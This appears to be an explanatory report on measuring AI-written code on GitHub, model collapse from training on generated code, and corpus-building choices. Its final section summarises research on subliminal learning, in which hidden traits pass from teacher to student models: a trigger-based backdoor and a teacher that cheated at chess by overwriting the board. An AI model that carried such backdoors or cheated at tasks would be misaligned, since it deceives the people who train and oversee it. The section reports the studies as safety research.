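| Accounts, message signatures and name suffixes | Commits that name a tool | Commits with no mark, or whose mark disappeared in a squash merge |
| Settings files | Projects set up for a tool | How much code the tool wrote, and projects that don't publish the file |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed by recognisable agents | Code that agents commit directly |
| Comments | Code whose author credits AI | AI code without such a comment |
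| Classifier | Code that resembles known machine output | Machine-written code that looks human (and it counts some human code by mistake) |

### Lower and upper limits

Counting declared marks gives a lower limit on machine-written code, provided the search misses more machine-written commits than it falsely matches. It probably misses many. Developers can switch off Claude Code's trailer, and some tell their agents never to sign a commit. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with signs of an agent had no such signs in their commits. About a fifth of projects with agent files kept all those files out of the repository.

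Commit sizes also suggest hidden agent use. Commits without an agent's mark added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. Robbes and colleagues think agents wrote many of the larger commits. But newer projects also have more code to add, so size alone can't show how many of these commits came from agents.

Another approach estimates the total number of Claude Code commits from the overlap between two searches, much as biologists estimate an animal population from how many tagged animals they catch again. Of the 28,154 commits from Claude Code's account, 21,971 (78%) also had a message signature. If the same share of all Claude Code commits had signatures, the total would be about 1.1 million. But a developer who hides one mark probably hides the other, so the total could be much higher.

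An upper limit requires evidence that people wrote some of the code. The crudest method is to treat all code written since capable coding models appeared as possibly machine-written. A random sample can give a tighter limit. Suppose a researcher asks the developers of 1,000 randomly chosen recent commits whether AI wrote any of the code. If 300 say yes, 500 say no and 200 don't reply, then between 30% and 50% of recent commits contain AI-written code, apart from sampling error and false answers.

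A classifier can also give an upper limit. The researcher sets the false-positive rate in the formula to zero and uses the lowest plausible value for the share of machine-written code that the classifier finds. If the classifier flags 34% of functions and finds at least 70% of the machine-written ones, at most 49% of the functions are machine-written.

### When a tool's defaults change

A jump in declared marks may come from a software update instead of greater use of AI. According to heise online's *WTF*, a new default made VS Code add a line crediting Copilot as co-author whenever a developer used a Copilot feature, even an inline completion. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that the line also appeared when developers had not used Copilot, and that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. The number of these lines could therefore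 have risen and then fallen without any change in how developers worked.

Counts can also miss growth when a tool changes where it keeps its files. Cursor moved its rules from `.cursorrules` files to a folder called `.cursor`. Khosravani and Mockus counted 28,909 of the old files in December 2024 and only 29,689 in April 2026. In October 2025, GitHub searches by Robbes and colleagues returned about 98,300 matches for the folder and 16,600 for the old file.

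A count for one tool can be too high when other tools adopt the same convention. The census attributes `AGENTS.md` files to Codex, which introduced them, but many other agents now read them too.

A researcher can catch some of these errors by counting each mark separately and recording when each tool changed its defaults. If a tool's trailers double in the week of an update while its other traces stay level, the update is a more likely cause than increased use.

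## What repeated training on generated code does to a model

Training on machine-written code can lead to model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety from one generation of models to the next, but even a good count of that code isn't enough to predict whether it will. In experiments, the damage ranges from severe to none, depending mainly on whether the original data stays in the training set and how the generated code is selected.

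### A distribution that shrinks

The simplest case needs no language model. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance measures how widely the values spread. Then repeat these steps:

1. Draw 100 values from the current distribution.
2. Calculate their average and their variance.
3. Replace the current distribution with a normal distribution that has this average and variance, and discard the 100 values.

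The calculated variance is on average 1% too low, because the sample mean comes from the same 100 values and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. The error compounds with each generation, so the expected variance after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ times the original, which is 90% after 10 generations and 37% after 100. The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

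Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% error on average, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations. A few runs with very wide distributions keep the average up.

Rare values disappear first. Only about a quarter of samples of 100 from a normal distribution contain any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Rare programming techniques can disappear in the same way. If one program in 5,000 uses a certain technique, a random sample of 5,000 programs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on a sample without the technique can't learn it, and neither can its successors unless new examples come from elsewhere.

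Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With a million values per generation instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% in 100 generations.

### The 2024 experiment with text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. The paper also proves that repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit, with a fixed sample size and the corrected variance formula, ends with zero variance.

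Sampling is only one source of error in their account. A model may also be unable to represent the data properly, or its training method may favour certain answers, and more data doesn't remove these errors.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given each 64-token block of the articles, the model generated the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next generation, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

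Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the real articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, so these models still predicted the articles better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, predictions became only slightly worse.

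Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

This was good evidence that a small model can deteriorate when its own output replaces its training data, but weaker evidence about models trained on the internet, where old pages usually remain when new ones appear.

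### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old data with keeping it. They analysed a sequence of linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of their inputs. The first model learns from real examples. Each later model learns from its predecessors' predictions, with random noise added.

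If each new dataset replaces the last, the expected error of the *n*th model is

E(replace) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of inputs, and *T* is the number of examples in each dataset. The error grows by the same amount every generation, without limit.

If each new dataset joins all the earlier ones, the error is

E(accumulate) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

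The *i*th dataset is only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise changes the model by 1/*i* as much as the first dataset's noise did, and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum of the 1/*i*² terms stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many datasets are added, so the final squared error is at most about 64% higher than that of the first model, which learned only from real data.

| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations, compared with the first | After 100 generations |
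|---|---|---|
| The newest generated data only | 10 times | 100 times |
| The same amount of data as in the last row, but all of it newly generated | About 2.9 times | About 5.2 times |
| The real data and all generated data so far | 1.55 times | 1.63 times |

Keeping old data also prevents the normal distribution from narrowing much. If each batch of 100 values joins the earlier batches, the expected variance is still about 98% of the original after 100 generations, and it never falls much further.

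Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output made each generation worse, while adding model output to them left the error equal or lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the stable outside source that protected the later models didn't have to be human.

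Accumulation did less well with images. Error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

### How much real data is enough

In practice new human work keeps arriving along with the generated material. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed this case. In each round, a fraction α of the new data is real and the current model generates the rest. Everything stays in the training set. If *t* is the number of rounds, they proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor in one special case, the error is at most a constant times

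t^(−min(p, α))

The exponent *p* describes how fast the same kind of model would improve with real data alone. If *p* is 0.5 and more than half of the new data is real, generated data doesn't slow the improvement, and halving this limit on the error takes four times as many rounds. If only 10% is real, it takes 1,024 times as many. The model would still approach the true distribution, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice.

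Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds, on about a million tokens each time. The variety of its output fell almost to zero when the training data included no real text. When 10% of the data was real text, the model kept most of its variety and kept getting better at predicting unseen articles.

The proof doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the standard training objective for language and code models. It also assumes that real and generated data are separate, but Wang and colleagues point out that people and models now write software together. If the real data has a constant bias, the model converges to the biased version.

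Other results make it hard to name a safe percentage. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), 10% fresh data per round was too little, and errors built up until the generated distribution spread out. Each round trained on fresh data and the current model's output, without keeping all the data from earlier rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping earlier data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

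*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model isn't necessarily getting worse with each generation, though both problems can be called model collapse.

Researchers agree more about the extremes. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The share needed depends on the model, how accurate the generated data is, and whether old data stays in the training set.

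### Five rounds with four code models

In June 2026, Song and colleagues tested repeated training on generated code with four models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, StarCoder2-3B and Code Llama-7B. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts. The researchers used a selection rule to choose 5,000 of these programs, then trained the model on them for 3,000 steps.

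They compared five rules:

- **No check:** keep everything.
- **Compile check:** keep programs that Python can compile, which mostly means that the syntax is valid.
- **Quality check:** keep programs of at least 50 tokens that don't repeat themselves too much.
- **Perplexity self-check:** generate 20,000 programs and keep the quarter that the model itself finds most predictable.
- **Good-or-bad self-check:** generate 20,000 programs, compare how likely the model is to call each one "good" or "bad", and keep the best quarter.

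The compile and quality checks are external because their rules stay the same when the model changes. In the two self-checks, the model that wrote the code also judges it.

The table gives the share of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model and test | Start | No check | Compile check | Quality check | Perplexity self-check | Good-or-bad self-check |
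|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
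| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

Even the smallest loss, SantaCoder's with the good-or-bad self-check, was 39% of the original HumanEval+ score.

### When a self-check does nothing

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, and support this with a theorem. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and r(c) the probability that the check accepts it. Accepted programs then have the distribution

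q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall share of programs that the check accepts. Suppose the check gives every program the model might write the same chance *k* of acceptance. Then Z is also *k*, the two cancel, and q(c) equals p(c). The selected programs have the same distribution as the unselected ones, so training on them is the same as training with no check.

Suppose a model solves a problem in three ways, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its answers. A check that accepts every answer, or half of each kind, leaves these shares unchanged. If the most common solution is wrong and a test rejects it, the other two make up 75% and 25% of the training data, so the next model learns a different mix of solutions.

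Song and colleagues fear that a self-check will drift towards this useless state, because a deteriorating model may come to prefer its own bad style and approve nearly everything it writes. That is plausible, but the theorem only describes what happens if a model reaches that state and doesn't show that models do reach it.

The self-checks in the experiment kept at most a quarter of the programs, so they could not accept everything. The theorem would apply only if the selection had become unrelated to the code.

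The same algebra applies to external checks. In the fifth round, 89.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed the compile check, so it rejected a smaller share than the self-check did. A self-check that is strict and often right can have a larger effect than an external check that nearly all the model's output passes.

### Results that fit the conclusion badly

External checks did not consistently give the best results, which suggests they are not the key to stability. On HumanEval+, training with the good-or-bad self-check gave the highest final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, training with no check gave the highest final score for StarCoder2 and Code Llama. StarCoder2 ended lower with either external check than with no check on both tests, and the quality check gave lower final HumanEval+ scores than no check for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder.

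Collapse is clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder, but much of the evidence comes from the last round. After four rounds, the version trained with no check solved 21 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and the version trained with the good-or-bad self-check solved 14. One round later the ranking reversed, with the unchecked version solving 7 and the self-checked version solving 20.

Such swings suggest that chance plays a large part. The published robustness results come from single runs. Song and colleagues say they generated 200 answers per problem, but their round-by-round HumanEval+ scores all correspond to a whole number of solved problems, as they would if only one answer per problem had counted. If so, the 2.4-point gap between Qwen2.5-Coder's scores with its self-check and with its compile check is a difference of four problems.

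Song and colleagues deliberately reversed some of an external check's decisions to test the effect of mistakes. With no reversals, the model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score. It kept 4% when they reversed 5% of the decisions, and 26% when they reversed 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to how well the check works, but variation between runs is a simpler explanation, since it's hard to see why more mistakes would repair the damage.

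The training method may also have caused much of the loss. After one round with the compile check, Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 4.5%, far below the 26.7% it reached without the check. It then recovered to 12.7% by the fifth round. Fine-tuning might cause this sudden fall and partial recovery by disrupting how the model answers questions, whereas gradual collapse would not. Song and colleagues did not train the same models in the same way on human-written code, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss came from the code being generated.

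One experiment added 5% fresh, verified data to programs that had passed an execution check. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the check alone and 36% with neither the check nor the fresh data. The fresh data was probably too little to help, and the differences are more likely noise than evidence that good data made the model worse.

The external checks were also much weaker than ordinary software testing. In one analysis of 500 programs from the compile-checked training, 88.2% counted as passing after the first round. That included the 76.2% that stopped because they needed a library that wasn't installed, and only 12.0% ran without an error. None of the selection rules tested whether a program gave the right answer.

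In the experiment, this training procedure badly damaged four small models. The results don't show that external checks protect a model better than self-checks, or how well a strict test of correctness would have worked.

### Selected code can improve a model

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested a stricter check. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games from short descriptions, and kept only the projects that started in the game engine without an error. They added these to 111 reference projects that stayed in the training set throughout. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the base model instead of the copy from the round before.

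On 25 games of kinds the model had not trained on, the share of attempts that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% over three rounds, with 13.6% after the first and 30.9% after the second. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results. According to a judge that played no part in training, the share of attempts that both started and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

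A lenient external check removed the benefit. It accepted 887 of the original model's 888 attempts, although only 73 of those passed the strict check. After one round of training on projects it accepted, the model's success rate was 8.6%, about the same as before. This resembles the case in Song and colleagues' theorem, except that here the check that approved nearly everything was external.

Zhou and colleagues then used programming problems with hidden tests to measure how strict a check should be. A smaller model initially solved 20.4% of unseen problems. Training it on generated answers that had passed every test raised this by 5.1 points, to 25.5%. Training on the same number of answers that had passed at least half of the tests, but not all, added only 2.1 points. In a longer series of runs, the benefit was roughly proportional to the share of correct answers. Data with only correct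 answers added 7.4 points, and data in which half the answers were correct added 3.6.

Wrongly accepting bad code lowered the model's score much more than wrongly rejecting good code. Hiding three-quarters of the correct answers made almost no difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set, but letting in a quarter of false positives lowered the score by 1.6 points. Someone who selects generated code can therefore throw away a lot of it without doing the model much harm.

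Models can also improve by training on answers they have checked themselves. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had models write eight answers to each of about 9,000 programming questions, then check each answer in three ways, five times each. Each model trained only on its answers that passed every check. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised scores by an average of 4.2 points on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming contests. Training on unfiltered answers lowered the scores.

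Training a model on its own code sometimes improves it, even when the code hasn't been checked for correctness. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected one answer from a model to each of about 10,000 contest problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the same model on the rest. All six models they tested improved. A 30-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 42.4% to 55.3% on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

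The researchers attribute the improvement to how they sampled the answers. At each position, they excluded the least likely tokens, so training taught the model to avoid them too. In code, such tokens are often mistakes, especially where the syntax allows only one continuation. Where several continuations were reasonable, the model still chose among them. The share of problems it could solve within five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%.

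A more extreme test used sampling so random that about 62% of the answers contained no code. The same model still improved to 48.1%, so its gain can't have come mainly from training on correct programs.

The result from Zhang and colleagues shows that unchecked output doesn't always harm a model, but it is consistent with the theory of collapse. Removing unlikely tokens is similar to the early stage of collapse, when a model loses rare cases. One round may remove mostly errors, but repeated rounds could also remove unusual code that is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested only one round.

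| Experiment | What stayed the same between rounds | Check | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The prompts | None, weak external checks or self-checks | 5 | All four models got much worse |
| Zhou and colleagues, games | The base model and 111 reference projects | The game must start without errors | 3 | Success rose from 8.8% to 42.2% |
| Lee and Liang | Not applicable | Repeated self-checks, all of which had to pass | 1 | The 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points |
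| Zhang and colleagues | Not applicable | None | 1 | All six models improved |

### From these experiments to public repositories

Collapse should be much slower in real training than in Song and colleagues' experiment. Builders of code models have older human code and far more data. They also usually train a new model on the whole collection, so it doesn't start with the previous model's damage the way a repeatedly fine-tuned model does.

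Public code also contains information that a closed loop lacks. Song and colleagues used the same prompts in every round, whereas a coding agent responds to new bug reports, reads a project's existing files and gets error messages when its tests fail. Even if a model writes every line of a fix, the code reflects facts from outside the model.

Compilers, tests and reviewers filter public code unevenly. Many repositories have few tests, and in some projects the reviewer is a model, which may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the proportion of accepted code that is correct is what matters, so a check offers little reassurance if it lets many errors through.

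Old human code offers less protection for new subjects. A library released next year will have no examples from before coding agents existed, and agents may write most of the early code that uses it. If the agents share a misunderstanding of how the library works, the next generation of models will learn it from many projects that appear independent. A larger corpus would not fix this, because the added agent-written code would repeat the same misunderstanding.

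The largest model in Song and colleagues' experiment had 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model writes better training data. But larger models could still narrow the range of public code if several companies train theirs on the same repositories and the models write similar code.

None of these experiments trained a large code model from scratch, generation after generation, on a realistic mixture of human and machine-written code. The evidence suggests that a sudden, general collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep older code in the training data and select new code carefully. A gradual loss of uncommon techniques is harder to rule out, and ordinary test scores might not reveal it.

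Zhou and colleagues saw a small version of this when they trained a model on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test. The model's success rate on the first attempt barely changed, but the share of problems it could solve in eight attempts fell by 3.2 percentage points. A developer who measured only the first attempt would have concluded that the bad data did no harm.

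## Building a training corpus when authorship is uncertain

Someone who keeps older code in a training corpus still has to decide what to do with millions of recent files that have no reliable record of who wrote them.

### Five ways to treat uncertain code

| Choice | Main cost | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only code from before a cut-off date | The model learns nothing about newer libraries and language versions | Old code is almost certainly human-written, but it is unclear whether leaving out newer code improves a code model |
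| Remove code that has a mark or that a detector flags | Some human-written code goes too, and some machine-written code stays | A larger share of real data slows or prevents collapse in theory and in small models |
| Keep the code, with a label that the model can see | Many labels will be wrong | Little direct evidence for code |
| Keep suspect code but give it less weight | Some of the harm from both kinds of error remains | The same as for removal |
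| Ignore authorship and select on tests and quality | Most files have no tests | Strict tests have turned generated code into useful training data |

A cut-off date gives the most certainty about authorship, but it is hard to apply. The Stack v3 contains only the latest version of each file as of August 2025. If a developer wrote a file in 2015 and an agent changed one line in 2025, the file has a 2025 timestamp, and a date filter would discard the developer's work along with the agent's change. The timestamps are also only as accurate as GitHub's metadata. A builder who wants old code should therefore retrieve an old commit from each repository or start from an older corpus.

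Older corpora are much smaller. According to Hugging Face, the training version of The Stack v1, which has a 2022 cut-off, contains about 200 billion tokens, or 4% of The Stack v3's 4.9 trillion. Changes in collection and filtering explain part of the gap. An early cut-off also excludes more code each month, because GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Agents made many of those commits, but the others include most of the human-written examples of new software.

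A builder can also set a separate cutoff date for each repository, such as the date of its first known AI commit, which Mao and colleagues used. This retains recent code from projects that adopted AI late, but it also retains machine-written code from projects whose developers used AI without marking it.

Removing marked code produces fewer mistakes than removing code that a detector flags, but a builder who starts with files without their repository history would first have to retrieve that history, so a detector is easier to apply. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool for building collections of GitHub code, includes a classifier for machine-written code.

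The builder can label each file by putting a short line before it, such as "origin: before 2021", "origin: agent" or "origin: unknown". The model can then learn how the groups differ, and a developer can request one kind of code by starting the prompt with its label. Unmarked recent files need the "unknown" label, because labeling them as human would teach the model that agents' habits are human ones. This method keeps every file, and a later builder can reuse the labels for filtering.

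Weighting means showing the model suspect files less often, or counting them less during training. Builders already weight training data for other reasons. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for preparing models to work as agents, gives each programming language a weight that can differ from its natural share of the data.

Selecting code that passes tests has the best experimental support, since Zhou and colleagues improved models with generated programs that passed strict tests. But this method suits self-contained tasks better than a whole corpus, because few files can run alone. The quality filters for large corpora mostly check the form of the code. For example, The Stack v3 drops files in which fewer than 25% of the characters are letters, and source files whose lines average more than 100 characters. A neat but incorrect function written by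 an agent would pass both filters.

### Filtering 100 million files

Suppose a corpus has 100 million files, and 20% of them are machine-written. A detector finds 80% of the machine-written files and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones.

| | Human-written files | Machine-written files | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 80 million | 20 million | 20% |
| Files that the detector flags | 8 million | 16 million | 67% |
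| Files that remain after filtering | 72 million | 4 million | About 5% |

Filtering leaves 76 million files and cuts the machine-written share by about three-quarters, but it discards a tenth of the human-written code. Giving the flagged files half weight instead would leave a machine-written share of about 14% and lose the equivalent of 4 million human-written files. If the builder used the detector's flags as labels, a third of the files labelled "agent" would be human-written.

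The trade is worth making when the builder has more code than the model can train on. If the training budget covers only 60 million files, the builder can draw them from the remaining 76 million and lose little by leaving out the rest, provided that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly. The trade can also make sense for a special collection that needs mostly human code, such as one for studying how people write code. It would not work for a collection that has to be purely human, because 4 million machine-written files would remain.

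Filtering makes less sense when human code is scarce. Suppose a corpus has 50,000 files in a rare language, nearly all human-written, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of them. Filtering would delete about 20,000 human files and remove almost no machine-written ones. The false-positive rate for the whole corpus could still be only 10%, so the builder would not notice the problem without checking each language.

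It also makes less sense when little of the corpus is machine-written. If *s* is the share of machine-written files that the detector finds and *f* is its false-positive rate, it discards more human files than machine-written ones whenever the machine-written share is below

f / (s + f)

That figure is 11% for the detector in the example and 29% for the combined detector in *AI Code in the Wild*, which finds 72% of machine-written files and wrongly flags about 29% of human ones. On the same 100 million files, the combined detector would discard about 23 million human files to remove 14 million machine-written ones, and 9% of the remaining files would still be machine-written.

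These counts don't measure whether filtering would improve the model. A builder can test that by training three small models: one on a sample of the whole corpus, one on that sample after filtering, and one on a random subset of the sample, equal in size to the filtered set. Comparing the last two separates the effect of removing suspect code from the effect of having less code. The comparison should include the share of problems each model can solve within several attempts as well as in one.

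Current detectors make enough errors that, for a large general corpus, labeling suspected machine-written code or giving it a lower weight is easier to justify than removing it. Both approaches keep unusual human code in the corpus, and the builder can change the weights later if the evidence changes.

### What corpus builders have documented

Open datasets have the most detailed public records, but these cover licences, duplicates and deliberately generated data far better than they cover agents' contributions. According to The Stack v3's documentation, its source code "was written by GitHub users". Several coding agents were already in wide use when the crawl ended, but Hugging Face gives no estimate of how much of the code agents wrote.

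The full version of the dataset has a field called `is_generated`, which Hugging Face warns "may be unreliable". The field comes from go-enry, a program that recognises conventional generated files but not code written by agents.

Builders keep better records of the synthetic code they add on purpose. The synthetic code in *daVinci-LLM* includes a labelled NVIDIA collection, for which a language model wrote questions in 11 programming languages about short pieces of code and then answered them. The "non-synthetic" code from GitHub has no label for agents' work.

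*Priming Base Models* starts from a later NVIDIA collection of public repositories. It keeps a repository only if enough of its files import one another, usually at least 20%, and it groups related files so that the model can learn how they connect. It also strips "auto-generated" headers from files. This removes repetitive text, but if a header was the only sign that a program wrote the file, later users of the prepared data won't see that sign.

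One builder's omissions can pass to many others who reuse the corpus. NVIDIA and JetBrains both trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. *UltraData-Code* credits The Stack v2 with better "source provenance", meaning a clearer record of where the files came from, not of who or what wrote them.

Removing near-duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated agent code. The Stack v3's method breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens (here, roughly words), then divides the number of sequences two files share by the number that appear in either. It treats the files as near-duplicates if the result is at least 0.7.

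Removing files that share most of their five-token sequences catches copies but misses many slightly different versions. Two identical 100-token files have 96 sequences each. If a developer renames a variable that appears four times, well apart, in one of them, 20 of its sequences change. The files now share 76 of 116 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.66, which is below the cutoff for removal, so both stay in the corpus. An agent that solves the same problem in the same way for many projects, with different names each time, can therefore supply many nearly equivalent examples.

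OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the code corpora used to train their leading models. Outsiders can't tell how much machine-written code those corpora contain, whether the companies filter it, or whether they treat their own models' output differently from a competitor's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass on more than the visible content of what it writes. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on the teacher's output, although that output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise and extend their work in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The basic experiment has five steps:

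1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes data that has nothing to do with owls, such as sequences of numbers or pieces of code.
3. A filter removes anything that mentions or suggests owls.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on what remains. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

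Student models trained on the number sequences chose owls 48 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. In another experiment, they trained a teacher model to misbehave in many ways. Its students learned to misbehave from the numbers it produced, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

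Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model represents each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these lists can often change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. It slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including text about other subjects. By learning to imitate these small changes, the student learns a similar vector, which makes it favour cats too. They got similar results when the teacher wrote code instead of number sequences.

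A preference for cats would do little harm in a coding agent, but other traits can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 instructions about other things, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. Training a student model on the answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they chose different weights to train, the score rose to 59.8%.

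A second test used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In a third test, a teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

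The chess student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, but a code file contains only the tokens the model chose. The letter-counting student was trained only on chosen tokens, so that experiment is closer to training on public code. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a form of the backdoor using only chosen tokens, but with 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

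### The need for a shared base model

In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher and the student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The usual explanation is that the same small change to a model's weights has the same side effects only in models with similar weights. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, learning to write the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's preferences.

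More recent work suggests that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) trained thousands of small students under different conditions. Each student trained on number sequences from a teacher that favoured a particular animal. They counted how many students came to favour that animal more than any student in a control group did.

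| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains in the last column exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the average effect in the lower rows is even smaller. Still, far more students beat the controls than would be expected by chance.

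Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

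The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training.

These results suggest that the risk is small for someone training a new model from scratch on public code. That training starts from random weights, updates all of them, and uses code from millions of people and many different agents, whereas the experiments fine-tuned a finished model on data from a single teacher. The risk is higher for a company that fine-tunes a model on code from an agent with the same base model, whether the code comes from the company's own logs or from public repositories where that agent is common. For that company, it matters which model wrote the code as well as whether a model did.

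### What content screening can miss

Gisler and colleagues tested whether strict screening would stop a teacher model's preference for a particular animal from transferring to student models. The teacher was instructed to paraphrase ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also removed words connected with the animal. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher.

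The result was almost the same, 18.1 points, when every sentence was negative about dolphins. Some traits passed on less easily. Eagles gained 11.1 points from the ordinary sentences, but wolves and elephants gained less than 3, and the result for owls could have been chance.

A reviewer would have found little wrong with those paraphrases. A code reviewer would have the same difficulty with functions that work as intended, because tests and security scanners check each file for faults, while the trait may depend on small shifts across thousands of files. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, much of the preference remained even when they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies.

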